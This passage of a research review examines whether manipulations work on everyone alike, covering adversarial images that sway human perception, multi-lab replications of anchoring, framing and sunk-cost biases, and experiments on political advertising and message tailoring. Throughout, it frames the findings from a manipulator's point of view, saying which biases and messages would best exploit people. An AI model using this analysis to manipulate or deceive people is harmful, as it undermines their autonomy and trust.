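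Elsayed and colleagues altered each image to fool ten networks at once, after giving each network a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the center of gaze. Thirty-eight people saw the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing random patterns that cut short visual processing. They chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers added the same alteration upside down, so that it made the picture about as messy but no longer lined up with its contents.

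Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analyzed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. The alterations also pushed viewers toward a particular answer. For example, viewers who had to call an airplane a cat or a dog tended to choose the label the image had been altered toward.

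Elsayed and colleagues also counted how many individuals did worse on the altered images than on the upside-down controls. For cats and dogs it was 22 of 35 viewers, for spiders and snakes 16 of 24, and for broccoli and cabbage 23 of 32. That is two thirds overall, though some people took part in more than one task and so were counted more than once. If the alterations had no specific effect, about half would do worse by chance. Each person's score is noisy, so the other third were not necessarily immune. The counts suggest a weak effect on many viewers but don't rule out a stronger effect on fewer.

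With unlimited viewing time, the effect is smaller but still present. Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph and asked questions such as which looked more like a cat, even when the photograph showed an omelet. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 levels on a scale of about 250. In three experiments with almost 400 people each, viewers chose the intended picture roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

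In one of these experiments, with the smallest alteration, people made the intended choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that had not been used to make the images. The exploit therefore transferred much better between networks than from networks to people. The images influenced people forced to choose between two odd options, but viewers made few errors when asked directly what a single altered picture showed.

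Veerabadran and colleagues found that particular images swayed several separate groups of participants, though to different degrees, which is some direct evidence that the effect is shared. But a rate of 52 percent within a group could mean that everyone leans slightly toward the intended choice, or that one person in 25 always makes it while the others guess.

Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, showed altered images to 14 people in a brain scanner for 300 milliseconds each. The viewers were no worse at judging whether successive pictures belonged to the same broad category, living or nonliving. Elsayed and colleagues did find an effect, but this study used longer exposures, an easier task and images built on a single network, any of which could explain the different result.

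Other researchers have asked whether people can guess the labels that networks give to adversarial images. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found reliable agreement between people and machines on a wide range of images. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) instead found weak agreement that varied greatly between participants and images. They attributed much of it to educated guesses from superficial features such as color, and when they controlled for details of the experiment, agreement fell almost to chance. The dispute shows how easily the choice of images and response options can make people and machines appear to share a weakness, although guessing a machine's label is not the same as being fooled by the image.

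### Stronger pictures from sturdier networks

Much larger effects come from images made with robustified networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist small alterations. Alterations that change such a network's answer usually look meaningful to people too. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks to alter photographs by less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. They showed 119 people each image for 200 milliseconds and offered nine animal labels.

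About 90 percent of responses no longer matched the original animal. When images were altered to make people see a particular wrong animal, people chose that animal 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random guessing. Equally large alterations made using ordinary networks had almost no effect. People were still harder to fool than the robustified networks, typically requiring about twice as much alteration for the same disruption.

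Gaziv and colleagues pooled the responses of all viewers, and they list as an open question which of these effects are common to everyone and which are idiosyncratic. The averages still set some limits. An image that lost its original label for no more than half its viewers had a rate of at most 50 percent, so an average of 90 percent requires at least 80 percent of the images to have lost their label for most viewers. For the targeted images, an average of 60 percent requires only a fifth to have produced the intended answer in most viewers. So most of the images would have disrupted most people's judgments, but many of the targeted ones may have produced the intended answer in only a minority.

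These viewers may not have been making a mistake. In the experiments that tried to disrupt the original label, the effect was about the same for exposures between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so a longer look did not help much. Gaziv and colleagues count any answer other than the original animal as an error, but a picture of a dog with enough visible frog features added may reasonably count as a picture of a frog. The results are therefore good evidence that people see altered pictures alike, but weaker evidence that the same alteration can mislead all of them.

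### Images fitted to one viewer

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn how particular people see, which none of the image experiments above did. They generated about 20,000 pictures of handwritten digits that were ambiguous to neural networks, such as a shape between a 3 and a 7. After exclusions, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people, or roughly six per picture and 475 per person.

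They then compared three versions of the same networks. The first was trained only on ordinary digits. The second was also trained on the whole group's answers to the ambiguous pictures, and it predicted people's answers about 20 percentage points more accurately than the first. The third was trained further on one person's answers, and it predicted that person's answers about 5 percentage points more accurately than the second. This last improvement was small, but it appeared for 241 of the 246 people.

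Learning how people in general see thus improved predictions about four times as much (20 pp) as then learning how one person sees (5 pp). This ratio does not directly measure how much of seeing is shared and how much is personal. The 20 pp gain depends on how poorly the original networks predicted human answers, and would have been smaller with better networks. The 5 pp gain might grow with more data, since the individual versions had only a few hundred answers from each person to learn from. It may also include habits that have little to do with the pictures, such as answering "1" whenever unsure.

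Wei and colleagues next tried to exploit the differences between people. They recruited 18 new participants, arranged them in 18 overlapping pairs and had each person label 500 images. They tuned a network to each person, then generated images that one partner's network classified as, say, a 3 and the other's as a 7, and showed them to both partners. They counted such an image as a success if one partner answered 3 and the other answered 7, even if the answers were swapped.

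The tailored images succeeded 3 pp more often than the untailored ones from the first round. Among the successes, the share in which each person gave the answer meant for them rose by 12 pp. The second figure is better evidence of fit, because making an image more ambiguous could split a pair but would not control who saw which digit. However, it covers only the successes, so the gain across all images is smaller. For example, if 30 percent of untailored images split a pair, half of them in the intended direction, then 15 percent of all untailored images would work as intended. With tailoring, 33 percent would split a pair, 62 percent of them in the intended direction, so about 20 percent of all tailored images would work as intended. The starting values are invented, but with them about four out of five tailored images would still fail, even after each target had provided 500 answers.

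Using ambiguous pictures also makes the personal part look more important than it is for pictures in general. Suppose a viewer answers "3" rather than "7" when the picture's pull toward 3 plus the viewer's own leaning is above zero. Let the leanings average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If the picture's pull is zero, only the leanings matter, and two random viewers disagree half the time. If the pull is 2, about 98 percent of viewers answer "3", and two random viewers disagree only 4 percent of the time. The leanings are the same in both cases, but when the picture is clear they rarely change the answer.

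The data fit this account. The original, group and individual networks predicted about equally well on ordinary handwritten digits, and the individual networks' advantage was greatest on the pictures that people disagreed about most. By the same reasoning, tailoring a message should help most with people who are close to undecided, because a small personal difference can then change the outcome.

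## How far judgment biases hold across laboratories and countries

Psychologists have described many biases, which are regular ways that people's judgments become inaccurate or inconsistent. In anchoring, the first number people see pulls their estimate toward it, so a seller may gain by opening with a high price. In framing, different descriptions of the same outcomes lead people to choose differently. In the sunk cost effect, people stick with a plan because they have already paid for it. Anyone can read about these biases and try to exploit them in strangers, so they are natural candidates for universal exploits, provided that strangers share them.

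The evidence comes mostly from questionnaires about imaginary situations. Some questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, have correct answers and so can reveal errors. Others reveal inconsistent choices or ask what people would do. The results are therefore stronger evidence about judgment than about behavior when real money is at stake.

### How to measure variation between sites

In a multi-lab replication, many laboratories run the same experiment on their own participants, using the same materials and an analysis they agreed on beforehand. Each laboratory randomly assigns its participants to different versions of a question. Apart from translation, only the people and the setting differ between laboratories.

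Researchers often express each site's result as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the group with the higher average gives a higher answer than a random member of the other group 56 percent of the time when d is 0.2 and 92 percent when d is 2.

Even if the true effect were identical everywhere, the estimates would differ by chance. Three statistics describe how much they differ beyond that:

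- Q adds up the squared distances of the site estimates from their average, each divided by that site's squared standard error. With k sites and one common true effect, Q averages k − 1.
- Tau (τ) is the standard deviation of the true effects across sites, after subtracting the variation that chance would produce.
- I² is the share of the variation between estimates that is real, τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ is the typical standard error.

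Suppose five laboratories test two biases, and every estimate has a standard error of 0.2.

| | Estimates of d at the five sites | Average | Q | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong bias | 1.4, 1.7, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 | 2.0 | 22.5 | 0.43 | 82% |
| Weak bias | −0.1, 0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 0% |

The estimates for the strong bias have a variance of 0.225. Chance accounts for 0.04 of this, and the remaining 0.185 is τ². The estimates for the weak bias vary less than expected by chance, so its τ is zero. By these measures the strong bias is very heterogeneous and the weak one is perfectly uniform, but a manipulator would still prefer the strong one because it works at all five sites. A site's true effect would have to be more than four τ below average to reach zero.

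I² can also mislead because it depends on sample size. Olsson-Collentine, Wicherts and van Assen (2020), in *Heterogeneity in direct replications in psychology and its association with effect size*, point out that tripling every site's sample can raise I² from 25 to 50 percent while the true effects stay the same. Tau doesn't depend on sample size in this way, but it means little unless compared with the average effect.

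### What the Many Labs projects found

*Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reported the first large project of this kind, now usually called Many Labs 1. The project tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, 25 of them from the United States. In the anchoring tests, participants received a number clearly too high or too low and then estimated a quantity, such as the height of Everest or the population of Chicago. In the framing test, some participants chose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One program would save 200 for certain, while the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone. Others read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. In the sunk cost test, participants imagined having a ticket to a football game on a freezing day, either paid for or free, and rated how likely they were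 to go.

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) tested 28 findings on 15,305 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. About half the samples took each test. Under a strict criterion, 14 of the 28 replicated. The median effect size was 0.15, compared with 0.60 in the original studies.

| Bias | Project | Average d | Samples with a significant effect in the expected direction |
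|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | Many Labs 1 | 1.17 to 2.42 | 100% on each question |
| Framing | Many Labs 1 | 0.60 | 86% |
| Framing | Many Labs 2 | 0.40 | 45% |
| Sunk cost | Many Labs 1 | 0.27 | 50% |
| False consensus (two scenarios) | Many Labs 2 | 1.18 and 0.95 | 100% and 93% |
| Less-is-better | Many Labs 2 | 0.78 | 89% |
| Incidental anchoring | Many Labs 2 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Choosing versus rejecting | Many Labs 2 | −0.13 | 2% |

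False consensus is the tendency to overestimate how many others would choose as you did. In the less-is-better effect, people who each see only one gift rate an expensive scarf as more generous than a cheap coat, even though the coat costs more. The last row reports a test of the idea that people are more likely both to choose and to reject an option with strong good and bad points. The overall result was slightly in the opposite direction.

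The framing results are consistent with the same moderate effect at every site, although the effect was significant at only 45 percent of them. Single samples were often too small to detect an effect of 0.40 reliably, none showed a significant reversal, and the estimated variation in the effect between sites (τ) was zero.

The two anchoring results show that the effect depends heavily on the particular trick, so someone who knew only that numbers anchor people might wrongly expect both to work. Many Labs 1 presented the anchor as information about the quantity, and estimates moved a great deal, though part of that movement may have been reasonable trust in the questioner. In the incidental version, the number was merely present, for example in a product's name, and had almost no effect.

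Both projects also compared how much the results depended on the effect and how much on the sample. In Many Labs 2, results for the same effect in different samples correlated at 0.78, while results for different effects in the same sample correlated at 0.004. So sites barely differed in their average susceptibility to bias. They could still have differed in which biases affected them most, and 11 of the 28 effects did vary significantly between sites, though in most cases the variation was small.

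One effect varied noticeably with local loyalties. Many Labs 1 asked people whether they agreed with a quotation in praise of rebellion, attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. The average effect was 0.31. It varied across samples (τ = 0.16), partly because Washington's name increased agreement more in American samples than elsewhere. A manipulator could presumably substitute a local hero. The researchers made a similar change to the disease question, replacing "the United States" with the participants' own country. Callers also adapt the grandson story to their targets.

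### Strong effects vary most

Olsson-Collentine and colleagues pooled 68 effects from 13 multi-lab projects, including both Many Labs projects. For 48 of the effects, the variation between sites was not statistically significant. Among the 43 effects that they could express on the d scale, larger average effects tended to vary more between sites. The correlation between the size of the average effect and τ, the estimated standard deviation of the true effect across sites, was 0.77.

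Differences in measurement could produce this pattern. Suppose careless answers and unclear translations reduce a true correlation to 60, 70 and 80 percent of its size at three sites. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40, but a true correlation of zero would still be zero at every site.

The Everest question had the largest τ of any effect on the d scale, 0.69, with an average effect of 2.41. If the true effects follow a bell curve, 95 percent of similar sites would have effects between about 1.1 and 3.8, so the anchor would work nearly everywhere, but much better at some sites than others. Klein and colleagues suggest that the effect varied because participants at some sites already knew the answers better. If so, the anchor has less influence on people who know more, but it still pulls their estimates toward it.

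An effect that depends on local facts can vary widely between sites. Many Labs 2 tested whether people associate wealth with the north or the south of a city. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.20, and τ was 0.25. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the effect would reverse at about one site in five.

An average near zero could also hide strong effects that cancel out, if a trick works at some sites and backfires at others. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues found little sign of this. Among 22 effects whose averages were statistically indistinguishable from zero, τ averaged 0.018. But the projects had, on average, only a 43 percent chance of detecting small heterogeneity, so they may have missed modest differences between sites.

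### Western and other samples

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that psychologists had generalized about humanity from an unusual minority, people who are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). They collected evidence that WEIRD people are often outliers.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a well-known example of how perception varies across cultures. A line with arrowheads pointing outward looks shorter than an equal line with arrowheads pointing inward. In a cross-cultural study from the 1960s, American students saw the two lines as equal only when the first was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly affected. A common explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read angles like these as signs of depth. If culture can nearly remove an illusion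 this basic, biases about money or risk might not be universal either.

Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone dispute this explanation in *Is Visual Perception WEIRD?* (2025). They point out that the illusion affects other animals, appears in figures without straight lines, and affects people who were born blind and later gained sight. They also find the older cross-cultural data inconsistent. Their argument makes it unlikely that culture creates the illusion, but culture could still affect its strength.

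Many Labs 2 provides a more direct test for judgment biases. Klein and colleagues scored each country on the WEIRD characteristics and compared samples above and below the average score. Of the 14 effects that replicated, 13 were similar in size in the two groups. The exception was the association of wealth with north or south. A stricter analysis of the individual tests showed significant differences for three effects, but two of these were present in both groups and differed only in strength.

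Correspondence bias is the tendency to take what people do or say as a sign of their character or beliefs, even when the situation left them little choice. It is especially relevant to deception because it could make a paid endorsement seem sincere. The original experiment found an effect of 2.47 in its Western sample and 0.74 in its non-Western one. In Many Labs 2, the effect was 1.81 in the more WEIRD samples and 1.84 in the less WEIRD ones. This doesn't rule out a difference between the two original countries, because each new group combined many countries.

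The Many Labs samples leave much of Henrich and colleagues' argument untested. Most samples in Many Labs 1 were mainly university students, and the average age in Many Labs 2 was about 23. Students in different countries may have more in common with each other than with farmers or pensioners in their own country, and the projects did not include groups like the San foragers.

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge risky options by possible gains and losses rather than by final wealth, and that they give small probabilities too much weight. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Participants ranged widely in age, from 18 to 85, but two thirds had been to university. The results held for 94 percent of the items and for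 12 of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky had used to support the theory. The study did not directly test loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

The strength of the preferences varied significantly between countries on every item, but replication depended more on the item than on the country, as in the Many Labs projects. Between 69 and 94 percent of the items replicated in each country, while each item replicated in anywhere from 15 to 100 percent of the countries. Which question a manipulator asks would therefore matter more than which country they target.

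Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between money now and more money later. They tested for five anomalies, patterns that consistent preferences would not produce. In one of them, people take $500 now when told that waiting a year would add $50, but wait for $550 when told that getting the money now would cost them $50. Both choices are between $500 now and $550 in a year, so whoever words the offer can influence the answer.

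Ruggeri and colleagues found these anomalies at consistent rates across their diverse sample, and lower-income groups did not differ significantly from others. However, a population's choices correlated with economic inequality and broader financial circumstances. A population's patience may therefore depend on its economic situation, even if the same wording tricks work on rich and poor people.

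### The case that variation is the rule

Other researchers think multi-lab projects make people look too similar. In *Behavioural science is unlikely to change the world without a heterogeneity revolution* (2021), Christopher Bryan, Elizabeth Tipton and David Yeager argue that researchers should expect effects to vary with population and context. On this view, an average from a sample chosen for convenience is a poor guide to what will happen elsewhere, and a failed replication may reveal a condition the effect depends on.

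McShane, Tackett and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Replication Projects in Contemporary Psychological Research*, argue that no psychological study can exactly repeat another, so effects will vary between studies. McShane and several co-authors add that a shared protocol should keep variation to a minimum, so any that remains suggests much more in psychology at large. Goldberg and van der Linden, in *The Importance of Heterogeneity in Large-Scale Replications*, likewise argue that effects in Many Labs 2 varied enough to help explain failed replications.

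*Under my umbrella* argues that rating scales can also hide some variation, because answers already close to the end of a scale have little room to differ. The paper demonstrates this with four sets of replication data chosen as interesting examples, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Part of the disagreement disappears when differences between the people are separated from differences between the experiments. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024) did this by reanalyzing 86 sets of results. In 70 of them, different populations took the same test. In 11, researchers randomly assigned people from one population to different tests of the same hypothesis. In the other five, analysts examined the same data in different ways.

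The factor H = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²) measures heterogeneity, where σ is a study's standard error and τ is the standard deviation of the true effects. Multiplying the standard error by H allows for real variation in the effect, and H is 1 when there is none. The median H was 1.08 across populations, 3.36 across designs and 4.08 across analyses. H depends on sample size, as I² does, so comparing τ is safer. On the d scale, the median τ was 0.06 across populations and 0.23 across designs.

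The estimate for designs comes from only two papers. One of them, *Competition and moral behavior*, tested whether competition affects moral behavior using 45 designs from different research teams. When the data from every design were analyzed the same way, Q was 161.5, compared with about 44 expected from chance alone.

These results are consistent with Bryan and colleagues' view that context matters, but they suggest that the form of the test matters more than who takes it, at least among the populations studied so far. A manipulator who copies a proven message word for word can expect it to work about as well on similar people elsewhere, but one who writes a new message from the general principle alone has much less reason to expect it to work, as the two anchoring results illustrate.

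### Similar sites can contain different people

Equal averages across laboratories, like equal averages across groups, don't show that individuals respond alike. In the framing experiments, widely different patterns of individual responses could produce the same average. The effect of 0.60 in Many Labs 1 would arise if 63 percent of people took the gamble when they read about deaths and 37 percent took it when they read about lives saved.

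As with the two forged letters, these figures only set limits on how many people the wording would sway. If nobody reacts in the opposite way, the wording changes the choice of 26 percent, and the rest would choose the same program either way. At the other extreme, it pushes 63 percent in the expected direction and 37 percent in the opposite one. The first case seems more plausible, and would mean that framing works in nearly every population but on only about a quarter of the people in each.

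A very large average effect leaves less room for exceptions. As in the earlier example with attitudes, the standard deviation of individual effects can be at most twice that of people's answers. If the effects follow a bell curve, at least 89 percent of people move in the direction of the Everest anchor, which had an average effect of 2.41. The minimum is 72 percent for the weakest of the four anchors, at 1.17, and only 55 percent for sunk cost, at 0.27. The two anchoring percentages are rough because the answers were distributed quite irregularly. Still, anchoring with an explicit number probably moves most people, while the sunk cost results are consistent with nearly half being unmoved or moving the other way.

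An earlier experiment, cited in the 2020 replication of prospect theory, gives more direct evidence because it tested each participant on nine of the theory's paradoxes. The general effects held for most people, but nobody showed all nine, so even a person who shows most of these biases may be immune to the one a manipulator uses. The participants had low numeracy and came from a single online platform in one country, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

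## Whether the same message moves different groups alike

People care more about their politics than about trivia such as the height of Everest, so politics is a harder test of whether one message can move everyone. Researchers have shown the same advertisements and articles to people of every party and compared their reactions, mostly by measuring attitudes and voting intentions right afterward.

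### Forty-nine campaign advertisements

Persuasion experiments usually find small average effects. A popular explanation is that a message works well on some people and fails or backfires on others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this explanation during the 2016 US presidential campaign (*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, 2020). In each of 29 weeks, they showed 1,000 or 2,000 Americans either current campaign advertisements or a car insurance commercial. Viewers then rated the candidates from 1 to 5 and said how they intended to vote. In total, they ran 59 experiments with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people.

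On average, an advertisement moved the rating of the candidate it targeted by 0.05 points in the intended direction. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The true effects on ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07 points across experiments, so even an unusually good advertisement would have moved ratings by only about 0.2 points.

The table shows how much the effect on ratings differed between kinds of viewers, settings and advertisements. None of the differences was statistically significant.

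| Comparison | Difference in effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats minus Republicans | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Independents minus Republicans | 0.023 | 0.051 |
| Battleground states minus other states | −0.008 | 0.033 |
| Outside group as sponsor minus candidate's campaign | −0.012 | 0.043 |
| Attack minus promotion | −0.017 | 0.046 |
| General election minus primaries | 0.123 | 0.067 |

These results rule out large opposite reactions, such as the advertisements moving Democrats 10 pp one way and Republicans 10 pp the other. But they can't rule out differences that are large relative to the small average effect. Democrats' voting intentions moved 1.1 pp more than Republicans', give or take 2 pp, so Democrats could have responded several times as strongly.

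Settling this would take much larger experiments. A yes-or-no vote has a standard deviation of about 50 pp. An experiment that didn't adjust for people's earlier views would need about 160,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.7 pp. By Gelman's rule, detecting a party difference half that size would take 16 times as many people, or about 2.6 million.

Noise can make the differences look large. If journals had published only the statistically significant weekly results on ratings, readers would have seen four advertisements. One, in late October, raised its score by more than 0.4 points (the original paper said 0.5, corrected in its *Errata*). The other three backfired, one of them by nearly half a point. Theorists could easily have invented reasons why those four were different.

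There were some signs of fit effects. Democrats' ratings moved 0.106 points after pro-Democratic advertisements and −0.026 after pro-Republican ones, while Republicans' ratings moved 0.04 to 0.05 points after either kind. Splitting these four numbers into shared and personal parts gives fit terms of about 0.03 points, not much smaller than the overall average of 0.04, although they could still be due to chance. Neither campaign could gain much from this by tailoring, since each would show only its own advertisements and could at most choose who sees them.

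Coppock and colleagues also divided each experiment's viewers into six groups by party and by whether they lived in a battleground state. Across these groups and advertisements, the standard deviation of the true effects on ratings was 0.15 points, three times the average effect. Party and residence predicted little by themselves, so the extra variation could mean that particular advertisements suited particular groups, or it could arise because variation is hard to estimate in such small groups. For voting intentions, dividing the viewers did not increase the estimated variation, which stayed at about 2 pp.

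### How groups can move together and still disagree

Coppock (2022) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* that when people in opposing groups receive facts or arguments about public policy, they move in the direction of that information by similar, usually small amounts. A typical article or video moves attitudes by about 5 percentage points, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days.

Groups can respond alike to the same message and still disagree deeply because they start from different places. If 80 percent of one group and 30 percent of another support a policy, and an article adds 5 percentage points in each, the gap is still 50 points. Groups that react identically can also drift apart if they see different messages. Suppose two groups both start at 50 percent support, and every message moves either group by 1 point. If one group sees 20 messages in favor and 5 against, while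 the other sees the reverse, they end up at 65 and 35 percent.

In one of the book's examples, the effects are "parallel" only in a loose sense. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby had people read an article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favor of a flat tax, then compared their views with those of people who hadn't read it. In an online sample, the article raised support by 1.13 points on a 7-point scale among Republicans and by 0.54 among Democrats. It persuaded both groups but widened the gap between them, and the difference between the two effects is unlikely to be due to chance. Ten days later, 80 percent of the effect remained among Republicans and 58 percent among Democrats, or roughly 0.9 and 0.3 points.

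In a discussion that Coppock (2023) published as *Conversation Among Critics*, the political scientist John Sides asked whether a message that moves one party two or three times as far as the other still counts as persuasion in parallel. According to the book, such differences can occur but rarely matter politically. Someone looking for a universal exploit may only need a message that works on both sides. Unequal movement mainly affects how many people the message wins over in each group.

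### Party cues and backlash

Coppock's claim excludes group cues, which are messages about who supports a position. In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock imagines an uncle who argues for a border wall at Thanksgiving dinner. His progressive relative becomes slightly more opposed to the wall, because it now seems even more like something people like the uncle want. But the uncle's talk of security threats also makes the relative slightly more willing to spend on other border protections. The relative likes the uncle much less afterward, and this dislike is easy to mistake for a failure to persuade.

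*Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast from ten experiments with 85,191 respondents during the COVID-19 pandemic. In October 2020, before vaccines were available, telling people that Donald Trump endorsed a vaccine lowered the share who intended to get it by 9 percentage points on average. The share fell among Democrats but rose among strong Republicans. A campaign that had only this endorsement to use should therefore have shown it to strong Republicans and not to Democrats.

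Even so, an endorsement from Anthony Fauci, a government infectious-disease expert, raised intentions by 5.5 pp with no clear difference between the parties, so one endorsement could still have worked for everyone that month. By April 2021, Fauci's endorsement no longer had a clear effect on people still unvaccinated, and endorsements from Joe Biden and Barack Obama lowered their intentions by about 10 pp.

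Official guidance moved the parties much more evenly. In June 2021, the government's disease-control agency recommended masks indoors only for unvaccinated people. Mentioning the recommendation raised support for that policy by 6 percentage points. The estimated effects on strong Republicans and strong Democrats were within 1 point of each other, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

Baxter-King and colleagues also used equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out a difference larger than a set limit. For the mask guidance, they showed that the parties' responses differed by less than 5 percentage points. For factual information about the virus and vaccines, they showed a difference of less than 10 points in three of five experiments. The 10-point limit is loose, because a typical message moves people by about 5 points.

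A cue's effect can also depend on how the source and the message combine. *Can Leaders Persuade?*, a CESifo working paper, describes an experiment in which people heard speeches for and against immigrants by both Obama and Trump, along with versions recorded by an actor. Both the message and the speaker mattered. Sharing other identities with the speaker may matter less. Poliscidata, a political science textbook site, summarizes eight experiments with 6,139 participants in which conversations were not meaningfully more persuasive when the speaker shared the listener's age, gender or race.

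Some researchers have claimed that plain information can backfire too. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper reported that supporters and opponents of the death penalty became more convinced of their own views after reading the same mixed evidence. If this were common, few arguments could work on a divided public. Coppock argues that such findings come from weak research designs and that stronger designs reverse the conclusions. None of the experiments in his book found backlash, and Porter and Wood found none when they tested more than fifty factual corrections.

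Backlash to information therefore seems rare, but people may still resist it when it is unwelcome. In the discussion with Coppock, Andrew Little suggested that people's wish to keep their opinions would more often weaken a message's effect than reverse it. Sides and Eunji Kim also questioned how often people encounter arguments without party cues. If most political messages carry such cues, real campaigns will divide people more than the experiments on information alone suggest.

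### From attitudes to votes and purchases

Even if a message shifts everyone's attitude equally, it can change behavior much more in some groups than in others. Suppose people buy a product when their liking for it reaches 70 on a scale of 0 to 100. Liking averages 60 in one group and 20 in another, with a standard deviation of 25 in both. An advertisement that adds 2 points to everyone's liking leads another 3 percent of the first group to buy, but only another 0.5 percent of the second. The effect on purchases is six times as large in the first group, though even there nearly everyone buys what they would have bought without the advertisement.

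Votes work in much the same way, since a small shift in opinion changes a vote only when the person is already close to switching. A persuader who wants to change behavior therefore has a reason to look for such people, even when the same message suits everyone.

Sides points out that survey experiments also force people to take in the message. Kim and Little stress that people elsewhere can choose whether to see it. A message could therefore move both parties equally in an experiment but reach only one of them in ordinary life. A field experiment by Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) avoided both problems by running online advertisements, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and measuring actual votes in each precinct. The estimate was fairly precise and showed little effect on the Democratic share, although precinct totals don't show who changed their vote.

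### Finding a better message for everyone

Messages also differ in how well they work overall. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 617 advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people through the company Swayable. The analysis used the company's complete archive, so unfavorable results were not left out.

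| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 pp | 1.4 pp |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 pp | 0.5 pp |
| 2020, president | 0.8 pp | 0.3 pp |

The standard deviation is about half the average, so advertisements are commonly 50 percent better or worse than average. Independents moved somewhat more than partisans, while men and women moved about equally.

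Theory is little help in picking the better advertisements. Hewitt and colleagues checked features such as tone, emotion, messenger and use of facts, and almost none of them predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. They cite similar results from commercial tests. In an analysis of 4,964 website design experiments, the average effect was close to zero (−0.001 standard deviations), but the effects had a spread of 0.043. Campaigns and web designers therefore have to test several versions to find an effective one.

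Those tests need to be large. For example, a campaign might test 15 presidential advertisements whose true effects vary as much as they did in 2020. If viewers' answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for their earlier views, the winner of a test with 700 viewers per advertisement, about as many as in the presidential tests, would be about 0.24 pp better than the average advertisement. With 10,000 viewers each, it would be about 0.5 pp better, which is most of the 0.59 pp the campaign could gain if it knew the true effects.

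At the prices that Hewitt and colleagues use, making the 15 advertisements and testing each on 10,000 people would cost $600,000, which is plausible for a campaign with $5 million to spend on media. In their simulations, such a campaign does best by spending roughly a tenth of its budget on testing, which adds about 15,000 votes to the 25,000 it would win without testing. For a campaign with $1 million, testing adds only about 1,600 votes to 5,000. These figures assume that every advertisement's effect is smaller on the air than in surveys by the same proportion, which nobody has properly tested.

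A message that tests well seems to stay effective for a while. Coppock and colleagues showed seven of their advertisements in more than one week and found no significant change in their effects. Hewitt and colleagues reanalyzed studies that retested policy advertisements after six months and found that those that did better in the first round tended to do better again.

### When audiences rank messages differently

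Tailoring helps only if the best message for one group is not the best for another. *What's at stake in political messaging?* (Hewitt, 2022) tested moral reframing, a well-known method of wording an argument to suit a group's moral values. The expected differences between groups were unreliable and varied from issue to issue. This is evidence against using moral values to predict which message each group will prefer, but groups could still differ in ways that moral values don't predict.

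Even if audiences ranked messages quite differently, a good common message would achieve most of the gain from choosing the best message for each audience. Suppose a campaign has 15 advertisements and two equally large audiences. Within each audience, the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects is half the average effect, as in Hewitt and colleagues' data. The table shows how much the campaign could improve on an average advertisement if it knew all the true effects.

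| Correlation between the two audiences' responses | Best single advertisement for both | Best advertisement for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +85% | +87% |
| 0.5 | +75% | +87% |
| 0 | +61% | +87% |
| −0.5 | +43% | +87% |

With a correlation of 0.5, tailoring adds 12 percent of the average effect. If an advertisement moves voting intentions by 1 percentage point, tailoring adds about 0.1 percentage points, far too little for most experiments to detect. Two results are consistent with such a small gain. MIT News reports that Tappin and colleagues gained as much from targeting messages on one attribute as on several, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) found no evidence that customized messages were more persuasive than a single generic one.

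The last row is closer to party cues, where the same cue can attract one side and repel the other. In that row, tailoring doubles the improvement, from 43 to 87 percent. So for ordinary arguments, a persuader should first look for a message that works well on everyone, and tailor mainly the parts that show whose side it is on.

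## Whether some people are easier to mislead in general

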